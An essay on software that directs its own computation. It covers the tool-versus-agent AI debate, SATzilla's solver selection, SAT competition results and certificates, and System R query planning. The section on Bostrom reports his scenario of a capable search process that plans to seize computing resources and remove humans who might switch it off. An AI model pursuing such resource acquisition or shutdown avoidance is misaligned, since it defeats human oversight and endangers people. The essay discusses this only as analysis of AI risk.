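# Software that chooses its own computation: solver portfolios, query optimizers and compilers as precedents for AI

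## The dispute over programs that manage their own computation

Some programs decide, while running, how to do their work. The sorting routine in a common C++ library is a small example. It starts with quicksort, which is fast on nearly every list but very slow on a few. If quicksort keeps splitting a list unevenly, the routine switches to heapsort, which is somewhat slower on average but has no very slow cases. It uses a third method, insertion sort, for short stretches. The user doesn't see these choices, and the list is sorted correctly whichever method the routine uses.

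Larger programs make larger choices of the same kind. A database works out an order of operations for each query, a compiler picks which code to optimize, and some solvers for logic problems contain several solvers and a program that chooses among them. Engineers have built and repaired such software for decades, mostly without asking whether it resembles an agent, meaning a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have asked this, and they disagree. Some expect a program that manages its own computation to become more like an agent as it gets better at the job. Others think it can remain a tool, which supplies information and leaves people to act.

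*Self-directed computation* here means a program deciding during its own operation which method to run, on what, and for how long. Its *option set* consists of the alternatives it may choose from; the sorting routine has three. Optimization is *benign* if it changes only speed and resource use, keeps the output correct and does no harm outside the program. It is *bounded* if something the program cannot alter limits its option set, its time and its resources. The sorting routine's optimization is both, but optimization can have one property without the other. A program with a small, fixed option set may pick a method with a bug and return wrong answers, while a program that can add methods to its option set may only ever save time, without causing errors or harm.

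### Computing an answer and acting on it

The best-known case for tools comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It grew out of an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over an imaginary two-line program. The first line uses data to predict the result of a hypothetical action, and the second prints the prediction. Karnofsky compared the program to Google Maps, which gives directions but does not drive the car.

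A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the comparison into a general argument. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky held that in practically all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outdoes people at every relevant kind of thinking. He argued that such a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no reason to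 trick anyone.

Karnofsky also addressed the worry that a tool might need to gather data to score its options. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend further collection to its users, or perhaps draw on a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions", which is in effect a bounded option set.

Google's descriptions of Maps only partly fit this picture. In *Google Maps 101* (2020), Lau, a product manager, lists predicted traffic, road surface, and the size and directness of roads among the factors that decide a route, and describes how the software automatically reroutes a driver when it predicts a jam. The driver still controls the car, but Karnofsky's statement that Google Maps has no single parameter to maximize is too strong for the part that finds routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers describe the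 road network as a graph in which each move between stretches of road carries a reward of zero or less. They learn these rewards from trips that drivers actually took, compute them in advance for the whole graph, and use a fast search to find the path with the highest total. On driving trips worldwide, the learned rewards raised the share of routes that exactly matched the driver's own from about 43 to 50 percent.

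So at least this version of the system has a number to maximize. Karnofsky was talking about the whole package, including the display, and a narrower form of his point still holds. The number concerns a single trip, and maximizing it requires only comparing paths on a map.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute raised the sharper objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), which pointed out that most code acts without consulting a user. A computer reallocates memory without requesting permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without suggesting the change to its driver. People notice the software that makes suggestions to them, so they overestimate how common it is. Yudkowsky added that Google Maps cannot score every possible route. A designer would use a search method such as A*, which explores promising roads first, or a faster variant that guarantees only a route within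 a known factor of the best. The route the user sees therefore depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the scores.

Under Karnofsky's two-step definition, a program that directs its own computation counts as an agent. The sorting routine chooses a method and runs it, rather than displaying a recommendation and waiting. If the routine is nonetheless harmless, the reason cannot be that calculation is separated from execution. A better explanation is that the routine can execute very little.

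### When the search needs managing

Tallinn had already objected in 2011 that the calculation itself must be safe, since a powerful enough system might take over resources to produce or check its answer. He also remarked that nearly every AI system contains parts whose explicit job is to maximize something. Yudkowsky had made a related claim in an earlier essay, that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted this claim and found it vague in an argument reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He answered that modern software performs powerful optimization in tool mode all the time.

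In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mechanism behind the objection. The essayist Gwern Branwen reproduces the passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom considers a programmer who specifies only a formal test of success and leaves the software to search for something that passes. He notes that simple versions of this are already in wide use. Sufficiently sophisticated search methods may manage the search intelligently by deciding which regions to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to spend the available computing power. At that point, Bostrom writes, the machine may seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent".

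The danger lies in how the software plans its search. It looks only for a plan that meets its internal criterion, for instance a high probability of finding a solution within the allotted time. More computers would raise that probability, and so would the absence of anyone likely to switch the machine off. A plan that begins by acquiring computing resources and eliminating "potential interrupters (such as human beings)" could therefore score well, though nobody asked for it and the original question may have been innocent. Bostrom concludes that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can more easily see which criteria determine its output.

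Bostrom says such plans become available only when the software's abilities reach a sufficiently high level. His argument therefore predicts that simple programs, such as sorting routines and databases, will be harmless, so their harmlessness is not evidence against it. He counts pocket calculators as question-answering systems with superhuman ability in a narrow domain, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, but he does not suppose that they are scheming.

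However, the condition does not specify everything a program would need. To arrive at the plan Bostrom describes, a program must be able to represent acquiring computers as a possible step and estimate that the step would help. To carry out the plan, it also needs some way to act. A program does not gain any of these simply by getting better at choosing among three sorting methods. The disagreement is over whether programs tend to gain them as they become more capable, which depends at least as much on the options available to a program as on its intelligence.

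*Superintelligence 16*, the organizer's notes for an online reading group on the book, observes that Bostrom seems to assume that a powerful tool must be a search process. It might instead transform its input directly, or describe the consequences of a plan without selecting anything for its effect on the world. One commenter in the group was confident that no agent would emerge inside a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The commenter argued that if the solver is paused halfway, its next steps are exactly predictable even if the final result is not. But anyone with a copy of a deterministic program, even a dangerous one, can work out its next step by running it, so this kind of predictability is weak evidence of safety. Another commenter made the more relevant argument that safety depends on the set of actions from which a system can compose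 its plans. If every combination of those actions is harmless, even an agent is safe. This is easy to ensure for the sorting routine, but it gets harder as the actions become more general, because there are too many combinations for anyone to check.

### Why programs gain from choosing

In a 2016 essay that he has since revised, Branwen himself argues that even if people could keep AI systems as pure tools, they would not want to, because agents are more useful and also better at thinking. Agents are more useful because a human who must approve each step slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the rest of the system gets faster. They are better at thinking, he claims, because inference and learning become much more efficient when an algorithm can choose how to compute, on what data, and with which actions.

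He sorts these choices by level. His examples come mainly from neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on numerical weights that training adjusts.

| Level | What the system chooses | An example from Branwen |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a computation | Parts of the input to examine, memory to consult, how long to continue | Attention mechanisms; networks that spend more steps on hard inputs |
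| Inside training | Which examples to learn from, how far to adjust the weights | Learned learning rates |
| Inside the data set | Which new data to request | Active learning, in which a model asks for the most informative cases |
| Inside the design | Settings and structure of the network | Automated search over architectures |
| In the environment | Experiments and moves beyond the program | Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results |

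Sorting routines and database planners belong to the first row, which Branwen calls "actions internal to a computation". Even a small choice there can bring large gains. In queueing theory, sending each arrival to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, instead of to one random queue, cuts the expected maximum delay from the order of log *n* / log log *n* to the order of log log *n*. Choosing among three or more queues reduces the delay further by only a constant factor. Branwen also reproduces a list by Google's Jeff Dean of places where learned decisions could replace hand-written rules, including compilers, job schedulers and operating systems.

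A network that chooses how long to compute will use as much time as it can on every problem if it is trained only to minimize error. Designers therefore penalize each additional step, and someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. The network is then trained to balance the quality of its answer against the amount of computation it uses, and a badly set penalty distorts every choice it makes about when to stop.

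Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so it matches the tool when acting doesn't help and does better when it does. He notes that the proof assumes the system has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. Either assumption can fail in practice, and it is not unusual for a program that chooses its own computation to use more than it saves.

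A larger gap in the argument is that the proof shows only that more options cannot hurt an ideal chooser, not that a program with choices in the first row of the table gains choices in the last. Branwen expects programs to move down the rows because he sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and the more layers an algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. He then uses Bostrom's warning to support his own case. If dangerous creativity appears once a tool is capable enough, then anyone who wants a tool that capable must also bring about the creativity.

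Branwen argues that Google Maps was a poor example of a tool to begin with. He calls it a "secret agent" whose hidden reward is traffic and advertising revenue. He supposes that Google constantly tests variations on its users, whose driving changes road conditions and whose phones report the results. He adds that directions which suit each driver separately can worsen congestion for all of them. If so, the route finder is not benign in the sense above, even though it only displays routes.

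The researchers' account of the route scores supports only some of this. They name road features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, but don't mention advertising, and the scores are learned to reproduce drivers' trips. Those trips, however, come from people who were using Google's navigation at the time, so earlier directions probably influenced the data behind later ones, and Branwen's feedback loop looks real. Any hidden reward belongs to the company and its product decisions, and the search over the road graph has no access to it.

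### What each view predicts

Karnofsky's position implies that ordinary software can grow very capable without drifting toward agency, and that its failures will be scoring mistakes, such as a poor route or a wrong top answer. He later became less confident in the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once thought the distinction was probably why experts seemed unworried about AI, but had since concluded that their silence did not reflect a settled body of expert opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his longer account, adds that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods make it hard to see how a program reaches its results. He still saw some potential in tools.

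Bostrom's view implies that simple programs will behave harmlessly and sufficiently able ones will cause trouble, but it sets no date or threshold for the change. Decades of databases running without trouble therefore cannot refute it, though they can help show whether failures change in kind as programs choose more skillfully and from more options. Branwen makes the boldest and most easily checked prediction about ordinary software, which is that programs that make more of their own choices should outperform those that make fewer, and that their builders should keep handing over more choices.

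Four questions apply to every such program. What options does it choose among? What is its objective, and how does it estimate which option best meets it? What limits its options, time and resources, and could the program change those limits itself? What has gone wrong when people relied on it?

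## SATzilla: choosing a solver for each problem

Software that chooses a solver for logic problems is the easiest case to judge, because it picks from a short list and a separate program can check the answers. The problem here is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance consists of variables, each either true or false, and clauses. Each clause lists some variables or their negations, and at least one item on the list must be true. The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. For example, setting y to true satisfies both "x or y" and "not x or y", whatever x is. If a third clause, "not y", is added, no assignment works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

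Engineers translate planning, scheduling and verification problems into such formulas. Trying every assignment would take far too long, since 300 variables allow about 10<sup>90</sup> of them, and no known method is fast on every formula. Solvers therefore rely on shortcuts that suit only some formulas. A tree-search solver sets one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Given enough time, it either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. A local-search solver starts with a complete assignment and flips variables one at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. This can be much faster on satisfiable random formulas, but it cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

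Solvers that can settle both kinds of formula also differ a great deal. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) tested seven of them on randomly generated formulas, handmade puzzles and industrial problems. The table shows the share of instances that each of four solvers solved within 1,200 seconds, excluding instances that none of the seven could solve.

| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
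|---|---|---|---|
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

March_dl04 solved the most instances overall, but only half as many industrial ones as Eureka. Sorting problems into three bins would not be enough, because solver rankings also change within a bin. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the 2014 SAT Competition, one of a long-running series of contests between researchers' solvers. The best of 35 solvers solved 77 percent of 300 application problems. Choosing the best of the 35 for each problem would have solved 92 percent.

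### Rice's model

The computer scientist John Rice described this kind of choice in general terms in 1976, and researchers still use his model. It has a problem space of every instance *x* that might arrive and an algorithm space of the available methods. A performance measure *p*(*A*, *x*) records how well algorithm *A* does on instance *x*, such as its running time. Features *f*(*x*) are numbers that describe the instance, such as its number of variables. The selection mapping *S* takes the features and returns an algorithm, so the program runs *S*(*f*(*x*)) on *x*.

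The aim is to find a mapping with high performance, which Bischl and colleagues define as the best expected performance over instances drawn from some distribution. A mapping can therefore be excellent for one distribution of problems and poor for another. Rice did not say how to find the mapping. According to Kotthoff's 2014 survey, *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, people often wrote the rules by hand in early systems. Almost all later systems learn them from records of how each algorithm performed on past instances.

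The notation also shows two limits of such a program. Two instances with the same features get the same algorithm, even if they need different ones. And *S* always returns a member of the algorithm space, so better prediction cannot make it choose a method that nobody included.

### How SATzilla picks a solver

SATzilla, which researchers at the University of British Columbia first entered in the SAT competition in 2003, puts Rice's model into practice. Most of the work happens before a user submits a problem. The builders collect instances like those they expect, choose solvers whose running times are not closely correlated, and run every solver on every instance. They then use the results to fit a model of each solver's running time. Finally, they test subsets of the solvers on instances they had set aside and keep the subset that works best.

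When a new formula arrives, SATzilla07, the 2007 version, proceeds as follows:

1. It runs one or two presolvers for a few seconds, without analyzing the formula.
2. If the formula is still unsolved, it computes the features.
3. It predicts how long each solver in its portfolio would take.
4. It runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.
5. If the features take too long to compute or the computation fails, it skips the prediction and runs a fixed backup solver.

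The presolvers handle formulas too easy to be worth studying. On the mixed collection, March_dl04 solved 43 percent of the instances within five seconds, and a local-search program called SAPS then solved 14.5 percent of the rest within two seconds. This saves time and lets the builders fit their prediction models only to the harder instances.

SATzilla07 uses 48 features. Some are counts or ratios, such as the number of clauses, the number of variables and the ratio between them. Others come from brief trial runs, such as the number of steps local search takes to reach its best point. Xu and colleagues started with 84 features and dropped those that were slow to compute or unstable. Even so, computing the features could take 1,200 seconds on some industrial formulas, which was the entire time limit for solving them. Xu and colleagues capped feature computation at 60 seconds, and the 19 percent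 of industrial instances that reached the cap went to the backup solver.

To predict running times, SATzilla07 uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum to data. Running times range from milliseconds to weeks, so the model predicts the logarithm of the time. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is that logarithm for training instance *i*, and *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the list of its features together with selected products of pairs of features, the method chooses weights *w* to minimize

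Σ (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *w* · *φ<sub>i</sub>*)² + *δ*|*w*|²

where *δ*, set at 0.001, discourages very large weights. Runs stopped at the limit need special care, because all anyone knows is that they would have taken longer. Counting them as finished at 1,200 seconds would make slow solvers look better than they are. SATzilla's builders first fit a model that way, use it to estimate how long the unfinished runs would have taken, refit with those estimates, and repeat until the numbers settle.

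Knowing whether a formula is satisfiable makes solver performance easier to predict, but that is the question the user wants answered. SATzilla therefore fits one model to satisfiable instances and another to unsatisfiable ones, and weights their predictions by a classifier's estimate of whether the formula is satisfiable. The classifier was right on 94 percent of random instances but only 70 percent of handmade ones. A wrong estimate can lead SATzilla to choose a slow solver, but SATzilla never reports the estimate as its answer.

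In the terms used earlier, this is self-directed computation with a tight bound. For the mixed collection, SATzilla chooses among five solvers, and the competition's software stops the run at a time limit that SATzilla cannot extend. The builders started with seven candidates but dropped two, because an imperfect predictor sometimes does better with fewer solvers to tell apart. Branwen's proof that extra options cannot hurt does not apply here, since it assumed an ideal chooser. Kotthoff points out that once SATzilla has started a solver, it cannot switch to another, however badly the run goes.

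### Medals and measurements

In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, SATzilla07 won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. The version trained on random instances took gold in the combined event, which included both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and bronze in the unsatisfiable event. The version trained on handmade instances took gold in the combined and unsatisfiable events and silver in the satisfiable one. The organizers chose the test problems independently, so these results are stronger evidence than a test designed by SATzilla's builders would be.

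In their 2008 experiments, Xu and colleagues compared SATzilla07 with its component solvers. They gathered 4,811 instances from earlier competitions, of which 2,300 were random, 1,490 handmade and 1,021 industrial. They kept only the roughly 68 percent that at least one of the seven solvers finished within 1,200 seconds, and used 40 percent of those for training, 30 percent for tuning and 30 percent for the final test. SATzilla's times include presolving and feature computation.

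| Instances | SATzilla07's average time against its best component | Extra instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | less than a third | 20% |
| Handmade | about 45% lower | 13% |
| Industrial | more than 23% lower | 9% |
| All three together | 159 s against 389 s | 20% |

The gain is smallest on industrial formulas, where features take the longest to compute. Discarding the unsolved instances raises the percentage of problems solved above what it would be on the full collection, both for SATzilla and for the single solvers.

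In the same work, SATzilla's ranking depended heavily on how performance was scored. The team had not entered an industrial version in the competition, so it simulated that event afterwards with the official scoring rules. SATzilla07 solved 87 percent of the instances, more than any of the four medalists in the comparison, and had the lowest average time. Yet it scored below two of them, including Minisat07, which solved 72 percent. The rules split a purse of points for each instance among the solvers that solve it, and reward speed separately. This probably hurt SATzilla07's score, because a program assembled from existing solvers mostly solves instances that other entrants can solve too.

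The next versions of SATzilla predicted the competition score instead of the running time. This let the builders add local-search solvers to the portfolio. They had avoided these solvers under the old objective because a local-search solver runs to the time limit on an unsatisfiable formula without finding an answer. Under the new objective, such a run scores zero. The builders, rather than SATzilla itself, changed both the objective and the set of solvers.

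### What a wrong choice costs

Modern SAT competitions mostly rank solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. Researchers also compare a selector with two reference points. The *single best solver* is the algorithm that performs best over the training instances, and shows what a user could get without selection. The *virtual best solver* is a hypothetical selector that picks the fastest algorithm for every instance and takes no time to choose.

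If *m* stands for a cost such as PAR-2, the share of the gap that a selector leaves open is

(*m*<sub>selector</sub> − *m*<sub>virtual best</sub>) / (*m*<sub>single best</sub> − *m*<sub>virtual best</sub>)

A value of 0 means perfect selection, and 1 means the selector did no better than the single best solver. A value above 1 means the user would have been better off using that solver every time. Subtracting the value from 1 gives the share of the gap that the selector closed. The same measure works for other selectors, including programs that pick a language model for each request.

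Suppose there are two solvers, three instances and a limit of 5,000 seconds.

| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 s | 3,000 s | 10 s |
| Second | 4,000 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Third | timeout, counted as 10,000 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| PAR-2 | 4,670 | 1,040 | about 43 |

B is the single best solver, and perfect selection would be about 24 times faster. Suppose a real selector spends 5 seconds computing features for each instance. If it chooses correctly every time, its PAR-2 is about 48. If it chooses correctly on the first two instances but not the third, the times are 15 seconds, 25 seconds and a timeout, for a PAR-2 of about 3,347. This is more than three times the PAR-2 of always using B.

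A mistake on the first instance would have mattered little, because the selector would have used B throughout and scored 1,045. Counting correct choices is therefore a poor way to train or judge a selector, which needs to be right where the difference between solvers is large.

The example also shows why presolvers help so much. If a portfolio runs A for 10 seconds on every formula and switches to B when A has not finished, the three formulas take 10, 30 and 110 seconds. This gives a PAR-2 of 50 without computing features or making predictions.

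Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) trained a new version of SATzilla on solvers from that year's competition and compared it with the gold medalist in each category. The new version closed 79 percent of the gap in instances solved between the medalist and the virtual best solver on random formulas, 47 percent on handmade ones and 25 percent on application problems.

### How far the skill carries over

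Most early evidence for algorithm selection came from teams testing their own selectors on their own data. ASlib, a shared library of test data, makes selectors easier to compare. For each scenario, it stores every algorithm's performance on every instance, the instances' features and, for many scenarios, the time taken to compute those features. A researcher can test a selector by looking up results instead of running solvers. Its second release had 17 scenarios from six fields, including SAT, planning-like constraint problems and the stacking of shipping containers.

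The stored data show that a portfolio can include redundant solvers and wasteful features. In one scenario, 31 SAT solvers fell into four groups whose members behaved much alike, so Bischl and colleagues suggest that one solver from each group might be enough. In another scenario, one group of features could not be computed for 37 percent of instances and took nearly 9 seconds on average for the rest. Most of the library's scenarios, however, come from papers that had reported a gain from selection, so the library mainly tests how well selectors do where selection can help.

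Two competitions built on ASlib are the best evidence of how well the methods generalize. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports that each drew eight submissions from four research groups. Selectors were trained on part of each scenario and then tested on instances that were not in the training data. The contests therefore tested whether a selector worked on new problems from the same scenario, and whether one method of building selectors worked across many fields. They did not test a trained selector on a different kind of problem.

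The 2015 winner, a successor of SATzilla called zilla, left about 37 percent of the gap open on average, and the 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, left 38 percent. The 2017 scenarios were more varied, so the two figures do not show that there was no progress. Both winners greatly improved on always using a single solver, but the two lowest-ranked entries in 2017 did worse than that baseline, leaving more than 200 percent of the gap open on average.

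Performance also depended heavily on the type of problem. Among eight entries in 2015, zilla's average rank was 1.4 on SAT scenarios and 6.5 elsewhere. On industrial SAT problems, zilla left about 61 percent of the gap open in 2015 and 83 percent in 2017, when the collection was larger and there were fewer solvers to choose from. In a scenario that required choosing the best machine-learning algorithm for each data set, six of eight submissions closed at most 5 percent of the gap. Picking the best submission for each scenario would have left 29 percent of the gap open in 2017 instead of 38, so users still have to choose a selector.

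Luck also helped ASAP.v2 win. It did especially well on one scenario, where its result depended on random numbers. Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 random seeds and found that the chance of scoring that well was less than 0.5%. With its median score on that scenario, ASAP.v2 would have come third overall.

Luck can also inflate the performance of the virtual best solver. If each randomized solver runs only once on each instance, its score reflects whichever run happened to go well, which no real selector could have predicted. Some of the remaining gap between real selectors and the virtual best solver may therefore be due to luck. The organizers advised against using one random-SAT scenario for this reason.

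### Checking the answer separately

These failures don't have to produce a wrong answer, because SAT solvers can issue certificates. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is the satisfying assignment. A checker confirms that each clause contains at least one true item, which takes very little time even if finding the assignment took hours.

Showing that a formula is unsatisfiable requires a proof. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) describes this proof as a sequence of clauses that the solver derives, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. In the example above, "x or y" and "not x or y" together give "y", which combines with "not y" to give the empty clause. A real proof may contain millions of such steps, and the checker must confirm each step it relies on.

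Checking a proof can take longer than solving the instance. In 2020, the SAT Competition's organizers allowed 5,000 seconds for solving an instance and 45,000 for checking the proof (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021, *SAT Competition 2020*). One program checked and tidied the proof, and a second, itself proved correct by computer, checked the result. By 2025, entrants could choose among several such verified checkers. If the checker ran out of time, the instance counted as unsolved (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

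These checks catch bugs. In 2020, the organizers evaluated 64 solvers and configurations for the main track and disqualified six for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula. Another four produced invalid proofs and moved to a less restricted track.

A user who insists on a certificate for every answer does not have to trust the selector. Even if SATzilla misread every feature and picked the worst solver each time, the user would lose time but would not accept a wrong answer, because the checker does not depend on how the selector or the solver reached the result. A certificate covers only the formula, though. If an engineer has translated a chip design into the wrong clauses, a result proved for those clauses may not hold for the chip.

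Certificates are also not always required. The 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* require an assignment for a satisfiable formula in every track, but require proofs of unsatisfiability only in the main track, where solvers run on a single processor core. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes an experimental track that accepts solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates. Parallel solvers, which use many cores at once, are exempt from proofs because in 2020 the organizers knew of no efficient way for such solvers to record them. Without a proof, a false report of unsatisfiability may go undetected unless another solver finds a satisfying assignment.

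### Why competitions limit portfolios

SATzilla's success made it unpopular with some of the developers whose solvers it used. From 2013, the SAT competitions excluded solvers that explicitly combined more than two component algorithms. Bischl and colleagues, who include SATzilla's builders, describe a backlash against selectors. When selectors win overwhelmingly, new standalone solvers get less attention than they deserve, and their developers may resent it. Bischl and colleagues also thought the competitions tested selectors poorly, because organizers favor instances that are hard for current solvers, while ordinary use involves a mix of easy and hard ones.

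The organizers, Froleyks and colleagues, wrote that the rule was mainly meant to encourage people to write new solver code, and that research on selection was interesting but not the focus of the competition. In 2020 portfolios could still enter a No-Limits track, which also accepted closed-source solvers. The track was still running in 2024, with seven entrants (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024).

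The 2026 rules bar "pure portfolios" that combine core solvers by different groups of authors. Entrants may combine solvers that use different methods, such as tree search and local search, but not solvers that apply different strategies within one method. A team that wrote all the code itself may combine it freely, and the track for very large distributed solvers does not limit combinations. (AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete for separate prizes.) The MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for constraint solvers, allows portfolios in its open class.

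The people who restricted these programs wanted to protect the supply of new solvers, and were not responding to harm caused by a selector. Their concern was reasonable, because a selector can only be as good as the solvers it can choose from, and that set stops growing if nobody writes new ones.

### Do solvers need to differ?

SATzilla benefits from having different solvers that work separately. A parallel solver can instead run many searches at once and share the constraints they derive, and recent results suggest that these searches can be nearly identical.

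The main example is MallobSat, from a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In the 2025 parallel track it solved 337 of 400 instances, with a PAR-2 of 394.56. The runner-up, PL-PRS-Kissat, solved 334, with a PAR-2 of 406.87. MallobSat's designers jokingly labeled their setup "naps", for "not a portfolio solver". Of its 64 threads, or parallel streams of computation, 60 ran the same solver, Kissat, with the same settings apart from random seeds and the initial true-or-false guesses for a few variables (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025, *MallobSat naps in the SAT Competition 2025*). The other four ran local search.

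The threads cooperate by sharing clauses. When a thread reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out every assignment containing the combination responsible. It passes useful clauses to the other threads so they can skip those assignments too. This works even if all the threads start out identical, with the same random seed. Messages arrive at slightly different times, so the threads receive different clauses and their searches diverge.

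Making threads differ can even prevent them from using each other's clauses. A solver usually simplifies a formula before and during the search, for instance by eliminating variables. A thread that has eliminated a variable cannot use a clause that mentions it. In *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere (2025) found that on 768 cores a typical thread could take in only about 62 percent of the clauses it received. With simplification switched off in the threads, the solver finished 12 more of 396 instances and ran about 4 percent faster on the instances that both versions solved. On a single core, the same change made Kissat clearly worse. They then moved simplification into a separate process that runs beside the search and hands over a simpler formula when it is ready.

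These results weaken but don't overturn the case for a diverse portfolio in a parallel solver. MallobSat won in 2025 by only 3 percent on PAR-2, a margin that SAtRes' own announcement, *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), calls "rather small". MallobSat came first on unsatisfiable formulas but second on satisfiable ones, where a lucky search in an unusual direction can succeed. Schreiber and colleagues note that ordinary ways of making threads differ still improved performance in earlier tests. The result is also little evidence about SATzilla's original task, which is to choose well when there is only one processor and no other solver to share clauses with.

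In 2026 MallobSat's successor entry won the parallel track more clearly, solving 300 instances to the runner-up's 282, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). On 800 cores it solved 301 instances within 200 seconds each, though it was the only qualified entrant at that scale. The winner of the main track solved 276, with 5,000 seconds allowed for each.

The searching threads remained nearly uniform, but the preparation became more varied. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, describe a chain of simplifiers from different programs. Lingeling looks for a quick answer, while Kissat simplifies the formula. Satsuma, newly added, looks for symmetries, such as variables that could swap places without changing the problem, so that the search need not explore equivalent cases separately. If Satsuma changes the formula,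 Kissat simplifies it again, and the software gradually moves processors from the search on the old formula to the search on the new one. The software is directing its own computation here too, but its designers fixed the order of the steps in advance. Since the new chain and the larger margin arrived together, the 2026 win is weaker evidence for uniformity than it might seem, and variety may still help before the search rather than during it.

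The fast 2026 version does not produce proofs of unsatisfiability. The team also entered a "Safe" version, which checks the threads' proof steps while they work and confirms the final result separately. It uses CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, which cannot supply the necessary proof information. The Safe version performed much worse than the fast one. At the 2026 SAT conference, the group presented PalRUP, a proof format that lets many processors write and check a proof together. This should reduce the computation large parallel solvers need to produce certified answers.

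## How a database chooses a query plan

A database builds a query plan from smaller parts, whereas SATzilla chooses among a handful of finished solvers. A query over ten tables can have millions of possible plans.

Most people and programs query databases in SQL, a language in which a request describes the rows to return but not how to find them. For example, a request for the names of all clerks in Denver does not specify the order in which to read and combine the tables, or whether to use an index, a sorted list of values that points to the rows containing each one. A component called the query optimizer makes these choices and produces a query plan, the sequence of operations the database performs to answer the query.

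### The System R design

In the standard approach, a database's optimizer considers many plans that would return the same rows, estimates the computing resources each would need, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. IBM researchers developed this approach in the 1970s for an experimental database called System R, and Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues described it in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (1979). *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025), a Microsoft researcher's review of industrial practice, reports that the core of the design has barely changed since.

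The estimates start from stored statistics, such as the number of rows in each table and the number of distinct values in each index. In System R, a user refreshed these with a command, because updating them after every change to the data would have slowed down everyone writing to the database. The statistics could therefore be out of date.

System R uses the statistics to estimate what fraction of rows will satisfy each condition. For "job = clerk", it divides one by the number of distinct jobs in the index, as though every job were equally common. If there is no index, it uses a default of one tenth. For "greater than", it calculates the fraction from the highest and lowest values, or uses a default of one third if it cannot. Selinger and colleagues wrote that there was "no significance" to the one third, except that it was larger than the default for equality and smaller than a half. When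 a query requires two conditions, System R multiplies their fractions. Multiplying the number of rows in a table by the resulting fraction gives a *cardinality estimate*, which is an estimate of how many rows a step of the plan will produce.

A cost formula then turns row counts into a single number:

cost = pages fetched + *W* × rows retrieved

A page is a fixed-size block of storage, so the first term represents disk work. The second represents processor work, and *W* sets their relative weight. The objective therefore estimates resource use as a stand-in for running time.

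Joining two tables means matching their rows on a shared value, such as a department number. System R has two ways to do this. In a *nested-loop join*, it goes through the rows of one table and looks for matches in the other each time. In a *merge join*, it reads both tables in order of the shared value and moves through them together. If the first table supplies *N* rows, the cost of a nested-loop join is

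cost of reading the first table + *N* × cost of one search in the second

*N* is itself a cardinality estimate. If it is a hundred times too low, the second term is too.

When a query joins more than two tables, the optimizer must also choose the order in which to join them. Ten tables can be joined one after another in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. System R avoids trying them all by using *dynamic programming*, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. Joining a set of tables gives the same rows whatever order they are joined in, so the best way to add another table does not depend on how the earlier ones were combined. For each of the 1,024 subsets of ten tables, the optimizer can therefore keep the plan that takes the least work and discard the others.

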